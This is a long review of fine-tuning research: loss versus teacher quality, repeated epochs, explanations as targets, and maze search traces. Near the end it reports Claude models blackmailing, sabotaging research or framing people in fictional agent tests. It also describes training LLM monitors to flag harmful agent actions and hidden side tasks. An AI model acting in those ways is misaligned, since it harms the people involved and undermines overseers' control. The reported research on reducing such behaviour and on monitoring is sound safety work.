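The training loss levelled off at 0.2 to 0.3 on the R1 traces and at around 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces. Choosing the data with the lower loss would have produced the weaker student in all four cases. The three Qwen students did about equally well with either teacher on MATH500, scoring at least 95%, and the gaps between teachers appeared on the harder collections.

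R1's traces are longer, so its students might have scored lower only because they needed more training or a higher limit on answer length. The researchers trained two of the students for up to 4,500 steps, until their scores stopped rising, and the gap remained. They also raised the answer limit for three students from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens. This lifted the R1-trained Qwen2.5-7B from 49.5% to 54.9%, so the lower limit had prevented some correct answers. The students of gpt-oss were still ahead at the higher limit.

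### Where the low loss comes from

Training raised the share of tokens in the R1 traces with a loss below 0.1 from about 55% to about 75%. The tokens with the highest loss were mostly words that open a new step or change direction, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in the R1 traces and "Thus" and "yields" in the gpt-oss traces. For a selection of these words, the average loss after training was 1.53 in the R1 traces and 1.78 in the gpt-oss traces.

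That difference is too small to explain the gap in the overall loss. Even if all of the loss came from such words, lowering their loss from 1.78 to 1.53 would only reduce the average from 0.6 to 0.52. The rest of the gap must come from the mix of tokens. The R1 traces contain a larger share of routine tokens, such as those in simple sums, which lower the average.

The comparison of key words is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked the words from the tenth of tokens with the highest loss. The averages in both sets are high partly because of that selection, and the two lists contain mostly different words. The share of tokens with a loss near zero also differs between the two sets, and it doesn't depend on how the researchers picked the words.

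### Why losses on different targets are not comparable

Even without dilution, a loss of 0.25 on one teacher's traces and 0.6 on another's would not show which student had learned more. The expected loss on new text has two parts:

expected loss = entropy of the targets + excess loss of the model

Here the entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the next token for someone who knows exactly how the teacher writes. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) describes the entropy as the number of bits the best possible code needs to store the text, and the excess as the number of bits an imperfect code wastes. The entropy does not depend on the model, as the review *Machine Learning* (2025) points out, so it is a lower limit on the loss set by the dataset.

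Suppose one teacher always opens its solutions with the same word, while another picks at random from four, each equally often. A student that imitates the second teacher perfectly still has a loss of ln 4 = 1.39 nats on the first word, because nothing in the problem determines which word the teacher picks. That loss doesn't reflect a mistake that more training could correct.

Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 0.15 for the R1 traces and 0.55 for the gpt-oss traces. A student with a loss of 0.25 on the R1 traces is 0.10 above that set's floor, and a student with a loss of 0.60 on the gpt-oss traces is 0.05 above that set's floor. The second student would be the better imitator despite its higher loss. A researcher could estimate the real floors by computing each teacher's loss on its own traces, since both teachers' weights are public.

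This floor differs from the no-input loss, which is the lowest loss a model can reach without reading the problem. Even a model that makes perfect use of the problem cannot get below the entropy on new traces, though it can on its training traces by memorising which words the teacher happened to choose.

### Branching without following up

The two-teacher study attributes the worse results of R1's students to the way R1 explores. Neither the floor nor dilution explains them, since extra routine tokens should be harmless. The researchers took 100 traces from each teacher on the same problems, split them into steps of about a sentence, and had a language model label each step. Human experts agreed with 92.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

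R1 used about 260 steps per trace and gpt-oss about 113. A third of R1's steps proposed a new idea, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss, or about 87 proposals per trace against 25. After one proposal, R1 went straight to another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. The students learned to do the same. In one example, a student of R1 working on a problem about a rotated parabola repeatedly guesses where two curves cross without testing any of the guesses.

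To see whether the extra steps mattered, the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and trained again. The models trained on gpt-oss traces got clearly worse, as one would expect if each step depends on earlier ones. Those trained on R1 traces got only slightly worse, and improved on some tests.

The researchers then filtered the R1 traces by the share of steps that contained words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively":

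| Training data | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All R1 traces | 57.4% | 49.5% |
| The half with the fewest branching words | 59.6% | 50.7% |
| The half with the most branching words | 56.2% | 48.3% |
| All but the longest fifth | 54.5% | 44.4% |
| All gpt-oss traces | 62.7% | 54.6% |

The largest gain, 3.6 points, came from removing only the tenth of traces with the most branching words when training Qwen2.5-7B with the higher length limit. Removing the longest traces made results worse, so length itself was not the students' problem. For Qwen3-8B, though, the best filter closed only about 40% of the gap between the teachers. A better filter might close more of it, since counting words is a crude way to find aimless branching, but some of gpt-oss's advantage may have nothing to do with branching.

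### Other comparisons between teachers

Low loss isn't a reliable sign of worse results either. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 1.89 million prompts from three teacher models and trained a copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each set. The copy trained on answers from AM-Thinking-v1, which several of the researchers had helped develop, had the lowest training loss and performed best. It scored 84.3% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.4% for the copy trained on Qwen3-235B's answers and 70.9% for the one trained on R1's.

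Tian and colleagues interpret the low loss and perplexity as signs of good data, but the results for their other two teachers don't fit this interpretation. R1's answers had a slightly lower average perplexity than Qwen3's (2.9 against 3.0), but R1's student scored lower on three of the four tests, including by almost 10 points on AIME 2025.

Loss can also be low because the student has seen similar text before. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) compared R1 and gpt-oss as teachers on 242,000 mathematics problems. One student, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, had already been trained on R1 traces. Its loss on R1's traces started very low and hardly moved, while its loss on gpt-oss's traces started much higher and gradually fell. Such earlier exposure cannot explain the low loss of Llama3.1-8B or the Qwen2.5 models in the two-teacher study, because those models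 came out before R1.

Shmidman and colleagues found that the choice of teacher, gpt-oss or R1, made little difference to the students' accuracy. Nemotron solved 83.3% of the AIME 2025 problems after training on either one. They counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right, which can hide a difference in how often a single attempt succeeds. The other student, Mistral-Nemo, solved nine of the 30 problems after training on gpt-oss and seven after training on R1.

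### Equal loss on the same text

Comparing models on the same text removes the problem of different floors. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report such a case, with almost identical losses, in *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write the three-dimensional structure of proteins as a string of special tokens. Each run used a different set of structure tokens but included the same general text to preserve the model's other abilities.

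Seven runs ended with a training loss on the general text between 2.1663 and 2.1695. Scores on a 350-question sample of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, ranged from 72.6% to 76.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that someone relying on the loss would have judged all seven models equally safe to use.

That judgement may have been correct. The 3.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), and it was the widest of 21 possible pairs. Each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and three runs had the same score. The results are compatible with seven equally capable models, and also with real differences that the loss did not reflect.

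A clearer change was that reasoning became shorter in all seven runs. The original model used an average of 661 tokens of reasoning per question, and the trained models used between 331 and 379. Comparing the runs' losses could not have revealed this, because all seven had changed in the same way.

The protein results also include a case where token accuracy greatly understates the quality of the output. In the best run, fewer than 8% of the structure tokens the model wrote were correct, yet its structures had an average TM-score of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 usually counts as the right overall shape. The wrong tokens tended to stand for shapes close to the right ones, but token accuracy counts a near miss as completely wrong. Templated replies have the opposite effect, making token accuracy look better than the answers are.

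### Better results from fewer examples

In the repetition study by Kopiczko and colleagues, a rising token accuracy did accompany better results, even though it came from memorisation. They trained on long traces covering mathematics, programming, instructions and general conversation. Each update used one example, and they fixed the budget at 51,200 updates. A model could therefore see 51,200 examples once, 1,600 examples 32 times, or any similar combination. The score is the average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA:

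| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B: token accuracy | Olmo3-7B: score | Qwen3-8B: token accuracy | Qwen3-8B: score | Qwen3-4B: token accuracy | Qwen3-4B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 15.0% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 84.2% | 25.4% | 88.5% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 91.6% | 33.4% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 99.9% | 25.7% |
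| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 100% | 36.2% | 100% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 100% | 30.4% | 100% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high after repeated passes over a thirty-second of the examples as it did after a single pass over all of them. Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen each model's learning rate for the single pass, so the tuning did not favour repetition. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, Olmo3-7B also forgot less after many passes over 200 examples than after a single pass over more data.

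Meanwhile the loss on held-out traces rose substantially, which would normally lead a developer to stop training. The model also became more confident in its predictions on those traces. Ruan and colleagues saw validation loss and accuracy diverge in the same way on shorter solutions. They explained this as the model settling into its own wording, which is probably what happened here too.

Token accuracy on the training data tracks memorisation here. After one pass it is about 76%, and many of the tokens the model still gets wrong are presumably choices that the problem doesn't determine. The model can predict all of those only by memorising the traces, so 100% accuracy means that memorisation is complete. The scores stopped improving at about that point, which fits the finding that pre-memorisation accuracy predicts test results on school mathematics.

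Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, confirmed the advantage of repetition with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They kept the number of training steps at 640:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 examples once | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% |
| 2,500 examples, 8 times | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| 20,000 examples, 8 times, in larger batches | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |

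The last row shows that more varied data still helps when the model trains on it repeatedly, though this run processed eight times as many examples as the others. Ren and colleagues also found that scores on tasks unlike the training data often fell early in training and recovered later. A developer who tests a model after one short run might wrongly conclude that the data had damaged it.

### The limit of the stopping rule

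Kopiczko and colleagues propose adding epochs until token accuracy on the training data is close to 100%, then stopping. This works well for Olmo3-7B because the score barely changes after 16 epochs, so stopping late only wastes computing time.

The rule fails for Qwen3-4B. Its score peaked at 29.1%, when token accuracy was 96.1%. The score had dropped to 25.7% by the time token accuracy reached 99.9%, and it then fell to 12.4% as token accuracy rose another 0.1 percentage points. Token accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it is the same for a model that has just memorised its training examples and for one that has then trained on them another hundred times.

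Part of the fall may come from lack of variety, because with the number of updates fixed, going from 16 to 128 epochs also reduces the data from 3,200 examples to 400. The table therefore doesn't show how Qwen3-4B would have done after 128 epochs on 3,200 examples. Whatever the cause, a developer couldn't use token accuracy to choose between 1,600 examples and 400, since it reaches 100% with both.

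Answer length may be a better warning. Ren and colleagues found that it rose sharply early in training, when scores were often at their lowest, and then declined as scores recovered. In their most aggressive run, with a high constant learning rate for 16 epochs, scores eventually fell even on mathematics, and answers became longer again. However, measuring length requires the model to write full answers, which the stopping rule was meant to avoid.

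### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the gain from repetition came from the model learning to finish its answers, since an unfinished answer counts as wrong however good its reasoning is. Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch, and about 89% after 32 epochs.

For GPQA, they also reported accuracy on the finished answers alone:

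| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct among finished answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 62% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 99% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

The overall score is the product of the two middle columns. If the model had gone from finishing 31% of its answers to finishing 99% and had stayed at 43.0% on those, it would have scored 42.4%, slightly more than it did. By this arithmetic, finishing accounts for the entire gain on GPQA. (The paper's main results give the same three runs lower overall scores of 11.5%, 20.2% and 34.0%, but with the same upward trend.)

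This doesn't quite prove that the model's reasoning stayed the same. The 31% of answers that it finished after one epoch were probably on easier questions. If so, keeping accuracy above 40% while also finishing the harder ones would require some improvement. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models finished. The same breakdown for the AIME problems would help, because on GPQA a model that finishes every answer can get 25% by guessing.

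It is also unclear why repetition teaches a model to finish, and Kopiczko and colleagues leave this as an open problem. In every run, the model saw 51,200 complete traces. The single-epoch model saw more varied endings and still failed to produce them. The failure is unlikely to show in the loss, since only a handful of tokens in a trace of up to 10,000 determine whether the model stops.

### Traces with wrong answers

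If students mainly learn how to carry a long piece of reasoning through to an end, it should matter less whether the traces are correct. Kopiczko and colleagues tested this with traces from Qwen3-8B, which they divided by whether the final answer was right. After 16 epochs on 400 traces, Olmo3-7B had these scores:

| Traces | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 23.4% | 37.3% | 34.2% |
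| Wrong final answer | 29.3% | 40.0% | 33.3% |

The wrong traces worked at least as well overall as the correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong traces may come from harder problems, and that a long attempt at a hard problem is useful even when it fails. The two groups contain different problems, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of the problem. A wrong trace may also contain thousands of tokens of sound reasoning and only one bad step. The student can learn how to end an answer from a wrong trace just as well as from a correct one.

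Another result suggests that students learn a way of working more than the mathematics itself. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on traces about Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, about half the gain from traces about real mathematics problems. Training on the mathematics problems with the reasoning removed, leaving only the final written solutions, raised the score to just 17.0%.

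This works only if the model already has much of the ability. The same Countdown traces raised InternLM2.5-20B's AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Kopiczko and colleagues likewise suspect that repetition brings out abilities from pretraining and adds few new ones.

The content of the traces still matters, especially with more data. When Olmo3-7B trained on traces from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, its best score was 21.6% with 6,400 updates and 20.8% with 25,600. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, its best score rose from 26.1% to 35.5%. Ren and colleagues found that low-quality written solutions made Qwen3-14B worse than before training, with its programming score falling from 37.5% to 20.4%. Long traces also made models more likely to produce harmful content, which a developer who watched only the loss on mathematics would not notice.

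### Fitting the results together

The two-teacher study compared losses on different targets, each with its own lowest achievable loss, whereas Kopiczko and colleagues used token accuracy to track how much of its own training data a model had memorised. Token accuracy measured memorisation accurately until it reached its maximum.

In both studies, the students also failed in ways that appear only when they generate their own text, not under teacher forcing. During training, a student never has to recover from a string of its own untested guesses or finish an answer after rambling for 20,000 tokens.

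Repetition may explain some of gpt-oss's advantage as a teacher. Shmidman and colleagues trained on about 11.5 billion tokens from each teacher, which, given the average trace lengths, is about 3 passes through R1's traces and almost 14 through gpt-oss's. The two-teacher study also used about the same number of steps for both, so if each step held a similar number of tokens, the shorter gpt-oss traces were repeated more often. Repetition is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap remained after R1's students had trained for up to three times as long.

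A lower loss did go with better results in a study of pretraining where every model was evaluated on the same held-out text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. With ordinary training, validation loss reached its lowest point after 16 epochs and then rose steadily. To delay this rise, the researchers varied the task, for instance by replacing some input tokens with random ones or having the model predict text from right to left.

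All seven models trained in this way had a lower validation loss than the ordinary model (3.79 to 3.91, against 4.00) and a higher average score on five benchmarks (41.2% to 43.3%, against 41.0%). Among the seven, the rankings by loss and by score matched less closely. The model with the lowest loss came second on the benchmarks, and the one with the best average score had the fourth-lowest loss. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between low loss and high scores is about 0.6.

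Chen and colleagues warn that scores are noisy for models this small. Most of the top model's lead over the ordinary one comes from a single benchmark, COPA, on which the ordinary model scored 50%, no better than guessing between two options. Without COPA, six of the seven other models still beat the ordinary one, but by at most a point. The eight models' losses spanned 0.21 nats, about 65 times the spread across the seven protein runs, so the differences in loss were at least large enough for benchmark scores to reflect.

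## Explanations as targets: whether free-form text teaches more than labels

If most tokens in a templated reply don't depend on the input, an obvious remedy is to train on targets with more tokens that do. For example, each target can include both the label and an explanation of it in ordinary prose.

The case for doing this rests on how much a model can gain by using the input. Add up the loss over the whole reply instead of averaging it. Then:

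possible gain from the input = no-input loss − lowest loss with the input

For a rating from 1 to 5, the no-input loss is at most ln 5, so using the input can reduce the loss by at most 1.61 nats per example. A 50-word explanation might contain 20 words that depend on the input. If using the input reduces the loss by 1 nat on each, the total reduction is 20 nats. Varied prose also has no fixed phrase to learn, so the model can reduce its loss only a little without using the input. A shortcut that often gives the right label, such as a word that tends to go with low ratings, is not enough to explain the rating of a particular conversation.

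This argument assumes that the explanations are varied, although people and language models both fall back on stock phrases. It also assumes that the parts of the input that help predict the explanation are the ones that determine the answer. An explanation of why a reply about pruning roses sounds stilted will probably mention roses, and a model can lower its loss by copying that word without judging the style. Even if the model learns to judge the style when it predicts the explanation, it must also use that ability when it predicts the label.

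### Explanations are harder to fake than labels

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), an early dataset, supports part of the argument. It adds explanations for the labels in SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI is known to be flawed because some words in the second sentence give the label away, such as "sleeping", which appears mostly in contradictions.

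To test how well a model could do using such clues, Camburu and colleagues hid the first sentence of each pair. A model trained on labels still got 66 of the first 100 test pairs right. A model trained on explanations got about 7 right, while a similar model that saw both sentences got about half right.

Training on explanations as well as labels did not improve label accuracy, which was 83.96% with explanations and 84.01% without. The models were small recurrent networks in which separate components produced the label and the explanation, so learning to explain could affect the label only in a limited way.

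Many of the explanations also followed templates. Some workers wrote "Just because", copied the first sentence, added "doesn't mean" and copied the second. Camburu and colleagues searched for such patterns and replaced 11% of the explanations.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether training on explanations makes models rely less on shortcuts. They fine-tuned models of 140 to 774 million parameters on either labels alone or labels followed by human explanations, then tested them on examples where the usual clues point to the wrong answer.

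On SNLI, explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models less dependent on these clues when there was little training data. With more data, explanations tended to make most models more dependent on the clues. The results were more mixed for the T5 models and for a second task, commonsense questions. If explanations forced a model to use the right features, training on more of them should not have increased its dependence on the clues.

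### Rating conversations with and without explanations

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, report much more consistent benefits. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, to rate conversations from 1 to 5 for naturalness, comprehensiveness or staying on topic. They used six sets of conversations, ranging from chatbot transcripts to film dialogue, for a total of 18 combinations of dataset and task. For each combination, they trained one model on 10,000 ratings and another on the same ratings with explanations.

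The two models' training losses are not comparable, because one of them includes the explanations. Shah and colleagues therefore computed the test loss on the rating alone, using 5,000 other conversations. This loss was lower for the model trained with explanations in all 18 combinations. It also stayed stable for that model, while for the model trained without explanations it often started to rise after the first epoch.

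The predicted ratings were also less accurate here, although Ruan and colleagues found in school mathematics that a rising test loss doesn't always mean worse answers. After one epoch, the mean squared error was lower with explanations in 17 of the 18 combinations and equal in the other, with a median reduction of 23%. The error was also lower with explanations in 103 of 108 comparisons that tested on new kinds of conversation from a different dataset.

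Three language models each rated every conversation using four prompts, and the target was the average of the 12 ratings. One of the models then merged the 12 explanations into one. The explanations also lowered the error in all 18 cases on 500 conversations that human experts had rated, which suggests that they made the student a better judge of conversations and didn't only help it imitate the three models, including their quirks. Those conversations were probably easier to rate than most, because Shah and colleagues kept only the ones on which two experts agreed exactly.

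Comparing the test losses is fair only if the rating comes before the explanation. Otherwise, teacher forcing would show the model an explanation that reveals the rating before the model predicts it. In Camburu and colleagues' data, a classifier could identify the label from the explanation alone 97% of the time. Shah and colleagues use the phrase "label-explanation pairs", which suggests that the rating did come first.

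### Random words in place of explanations

Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random words. They did this for naturalness, using a mixture of all six datasets. The errors below are averages over seven test sets after one epoch:

| Text added to the rating | Mean squared error | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | 0% |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 21% |
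| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 | 45% |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 0.0150 | 53% |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 | 100% |

The model can't have learned anything about the conversation from random dictionary words, because they contain no information about it. Shah and colleagues suggest that the words act as noise that makes overfitting harder, much as distorted images can help train a vision model.

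Explanations may help partly because the added words reduce the rating's weight in the loss, so each training step fits the ratings less closely. If so, training on labels alone with a lower learning rate might bring some of the same benefit. Shah and colleagues list only one learning rate for all their runs, so their results can't rule this out.

The length of the explanations mattered less than their content. Explanations cut to their first 25 to 50 words worked about as well as the full 150-word versions, probably because they tended to begin with an overall verdict. Explanations of the rater's confidence also worked about as well as explanations of the rating itself.

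An earlier experiment scrambled the words of each explanation but kept them with the question they belonged to. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, fine-tuned three small models on three sets of commonsense questions, with explanations written by a larger model. These are the average accuracies:

| Target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
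| Explanation, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then explanation | 73.2% |
| Scrambled explanation, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then scrambled explanation | 72.0% |

A model that answers before explaining can't use the explanation to find the answer, so the 8-point gain must come from what it learned in training. Scrambling the explanations reduced the gain by only about 1 point. A few key words from each explanation, in any order, worked as well as the whole explanation. Wadhwa and colleagues chose these words by measuring how strongly each one affected a model's answer. Words chosen with word2vec, an older method for measuring similarity in meaning, brought no improvement.

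Scrambled explanations thus kept 86% of the gain in this experiment, while random words kept at most 53% in the other. The most likely reason is that Wadhwa and colleagues kept each explanation's words with its original question, whereas Shah and colleagues drew words from across the dataset. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models also differed, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from words tied to the particular input, and rather little from arranging them as prose.

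A direct test of free-form wording would train one model on explanations in ordinary prose and another on the same information in a fixed template. Neither experiment included this comparison. Varying the wording and order helped a great deal with the synthetic biographies, but there the model had to store new facts rather than learn to make a judgement.

### Explanations before the answer

Accuracy fell to 33% when a scrambled explanation came before the answer because the model then had to write scrambled text before answering. Coherent explanations placed before the answer can also lower accuracy. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks, with and without explanations before the answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. With explanations, accuracy rose by more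 than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the extra length caused the drop in accuracy by replacing each explanation with an equally long run of meaningless tokens. Accuracy returned to about the level reached by training on labels alone, so the content of the explanations caused the drop.

These meaningless tokens didn't improve on label-only training, whereas Shah and colleagues' random words did. This may be because a fixed sequence, like any template, soon produces almost no gradient, while random words remain unpredictable and so keep interfering with the fit to the labels.

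Zhu and colleagues also examined 100 questions that the label-only model got right and the explaining model got wrong. In 75 of them, the explanation was illogical or missed the point. In 23, it mostly repeated the question. In the other two, the answer contradicted the explanation. One task was to classify a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference. The model's explanation was that the item concerned a company's decisions, and its answer was "Business", but the dataset's label was "Science/Technology". A label-only model can learn to give such items the dataset's label without having to produce a reason for it.

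On 12 of the 18 tasks, the models' confidence also matched their accuracy better after training on explanations than after training on labels alone. The gains in accuracy were generally larger on harder tasks, which fits the large improvement in mathematics, where intermediate steps help a model calculate the answer.

The kind of explanation that helps can also depend on the task. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), explanations of properties worked better than explanations of rewards in 3D tasks. But when the task was to learn how to experiment, only explanations of rewards led to any learning on the hard levels, and using both kinds worked better still.

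### Training on a single label token

A model can also learn more from a single token than the argument for explanations implies. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained Qwen3 models as monitors, which flag harmful requests or dangerous actions by AI agents. Each example ended in a 1 or a 0, and the loss covered only that token.

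Training Qwen3-8B on labels for requests related to cyberattacks also improved its performance when it reasoned at length before giving a score, although the training included no reasoning. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, rose from 0.84 to 0.94. The training also made its reasoning more consistent. Before training, the model mentioned an agent's hidden side task in only some attempts, but afterwards it did so in nearly all of eight attempts.

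After training on cyberattack labels, the model summarised transcripts of agents at work and mentioned dangerous actions about as often as before, but more often described them as suspicious.

Rewording the prompt, or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0, made no difference to performance. By the test of new wordings, this is semantic learning from a one-token target, but it had limits. When Martin and Roger asked a trained model whether the user was French, it still answered yes for harmful conversations. A model trained to spot cyberattacks also flagged other kinds of harm when the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. In both cases, the model had learned its task from the training data and partly ignored the prompt. Further training on general instructions largely corrected this.

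Single-token labels can also lose influence when mixed with much longer targets. Martin and Roger combined 3,000 labelled examples with 200,000 ordinary replies averaging about 4,000 tokens, so there were 3,000 label tokens and about 800 million others. Shuffling the two sets together weakened the benefit of the labels. Training on the labels first preserved most of it, and giving the labels 125 times the normal weight also helped.

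The labels probably brought out an ability the model already had. In another experiment, Martin and Roger had a model reason about the data and then label it, trained the model on those single-token labels, and repeated the process five times. The model ended up almost as good as one trained on the correct labels.

Martin and Roger did not train a model on explanations for comparison, so their results show that a model can learn a task well without explanations, but not whether explanations would have helped. In preliminary runs, another model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved only slightly and inconsistently when it reasoned before answering.

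The choice of label can matter as well. In a small experiment posted on a forum in 2024, GPT-4o mini learned to classify 256 tweets by sentiment, with a prompt that asked only for an "evaluation". The labels for positive and negative tweets were "1" and "0", "Positive" and "Negative", "0" and "1", or "Horizontal" and "Vertical". All four versions also worked on tweets translated into French. But when the prompt asked for the opposite of the evaluation, only models trained with "1" for positive and "0" for negative, or with "Positive" and "Negative", ever switched their labels.

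All four versions did well on ordinary held-out tweets, so accuracy on those tweets would not have shown the difference. A meaningful label may connect the task to a concept the model learned in pretraining, while with an arbitrary label the model learns little more than when to produce each word. Each pair of labels had only three runs, and GPT-4o mini is now an old model.

### Prose with and without reasons

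In some experiments, all the targets are free-form prose and only the content changes. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios. In these tests, a model acting as an agent has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, and further training had these effects:

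| Further training | Size of dataset | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The assistant behaves well in both of the 30-million-token datasets, but in the second it also discusses its values and reasons. To produce these replies, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions about how to think, then removed the instructions before training. They got similar results when they limited every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. Replies with reasoning may be longer, so limiting the number of transcripts does not entirely separate the effect of content from the effect of length.

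In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. The unrevised replies were also free-form advice about ethical dilemmas, so the format and subject alone were not enough to reduce misbehaviour much.

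Training on scenarios like the test lowered misbehaviour on the test but not on automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. A developer who looked only at the test would have overestimated the improvement. The model trained on the advice dataset had the best overall score on an older version of the audits, even though the assistant in its training data only advises a user who faces the dilemma.

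In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The models could have just memorised the documents, so the researchers also asked them open-ended questions about values. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also tended to answer these questions better and blackmail less. This makes pure memorisation unlikely, although recall and behaviour could both have improved because some models trained on more text.

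They also converted the documents into conversations with much the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than those trained on the conversations, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. Both versions were free-form text, so how a text presents its content can matter even without a fixed template.

Variety also helped, but less. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to existing conversations, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the tests improved somewhat faster. The advice dataset differs from the test-like scenarios in subject, setting and the way its replies were written, so it is unclear which of these differences made it work with 28 times less text.

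## Long outputs that need not depend on the input

A long target gives a model more chances to learn from the input than a label does, but the model can still learn to write text that looks like reasoning and has little to do with the case at hand. This is hard to detect in ordinary prose because someone has to judge whether each sentence fits the input. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Semantics* by using reasoning that a program can check.

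### Search steps from the wrong maze

Researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. Each of the 500,000 training examples listed the walls, the start and the goal, then the steps of a search, and finally the path.

The steps came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps an "open list" of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and gives each cell n a score:

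f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to cell n, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from n to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score off the list ("closes" it) and adds that cell's free neighbours, until it closes the goal.

Each step of the search adds five tokens to the trace. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the trace begins with "create 1 3 c0 c3" and "close 1 3 c0 c3", where c0 means no moves so far and c3 means the goal is three cells away. If the next cell up is free, "create 1 4 c1 c2" follows.

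The checker replays these steps. It rejects a trace if a step is malformed, refers to a wall, adds a cell that doesn't border the last closed one, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never closes the goal, or that leads to a different path from the one the model gives. The path doesn't have to be the shortest.

Valmeekam and colleagues then made a second dataset in which every maze kept its correct path but came with the search steps of some other maze. This differs from the shuffling used to label boilerplate in tool-use data, which separates the whole reply from its input. Here are the shares of new mazes that the models solved:

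| Training mazes | Steps before the path | Same kind of maze | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Corridors without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Corridors without loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | From another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% |

None of the models had trained on the cave mazes, which a random walk carves out of solid wall. None of the traces from the models trained on swapped steps passed the checker. These models had learned to write a plausible search that didn't match the given maze, and then to solve that maze.

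Their answers did depend on the input. A path counts as correct only if every move leads from one free cell to the next and the last move reaches the goal, so a model can't solve 83% of new mazes without reading the walls. It must have learned to read them from the path tokens, since the input maze doesn't help predict the search of a different maze. The path is also the smaller part of the target, because a correct search contains every cell on the path at least twice.

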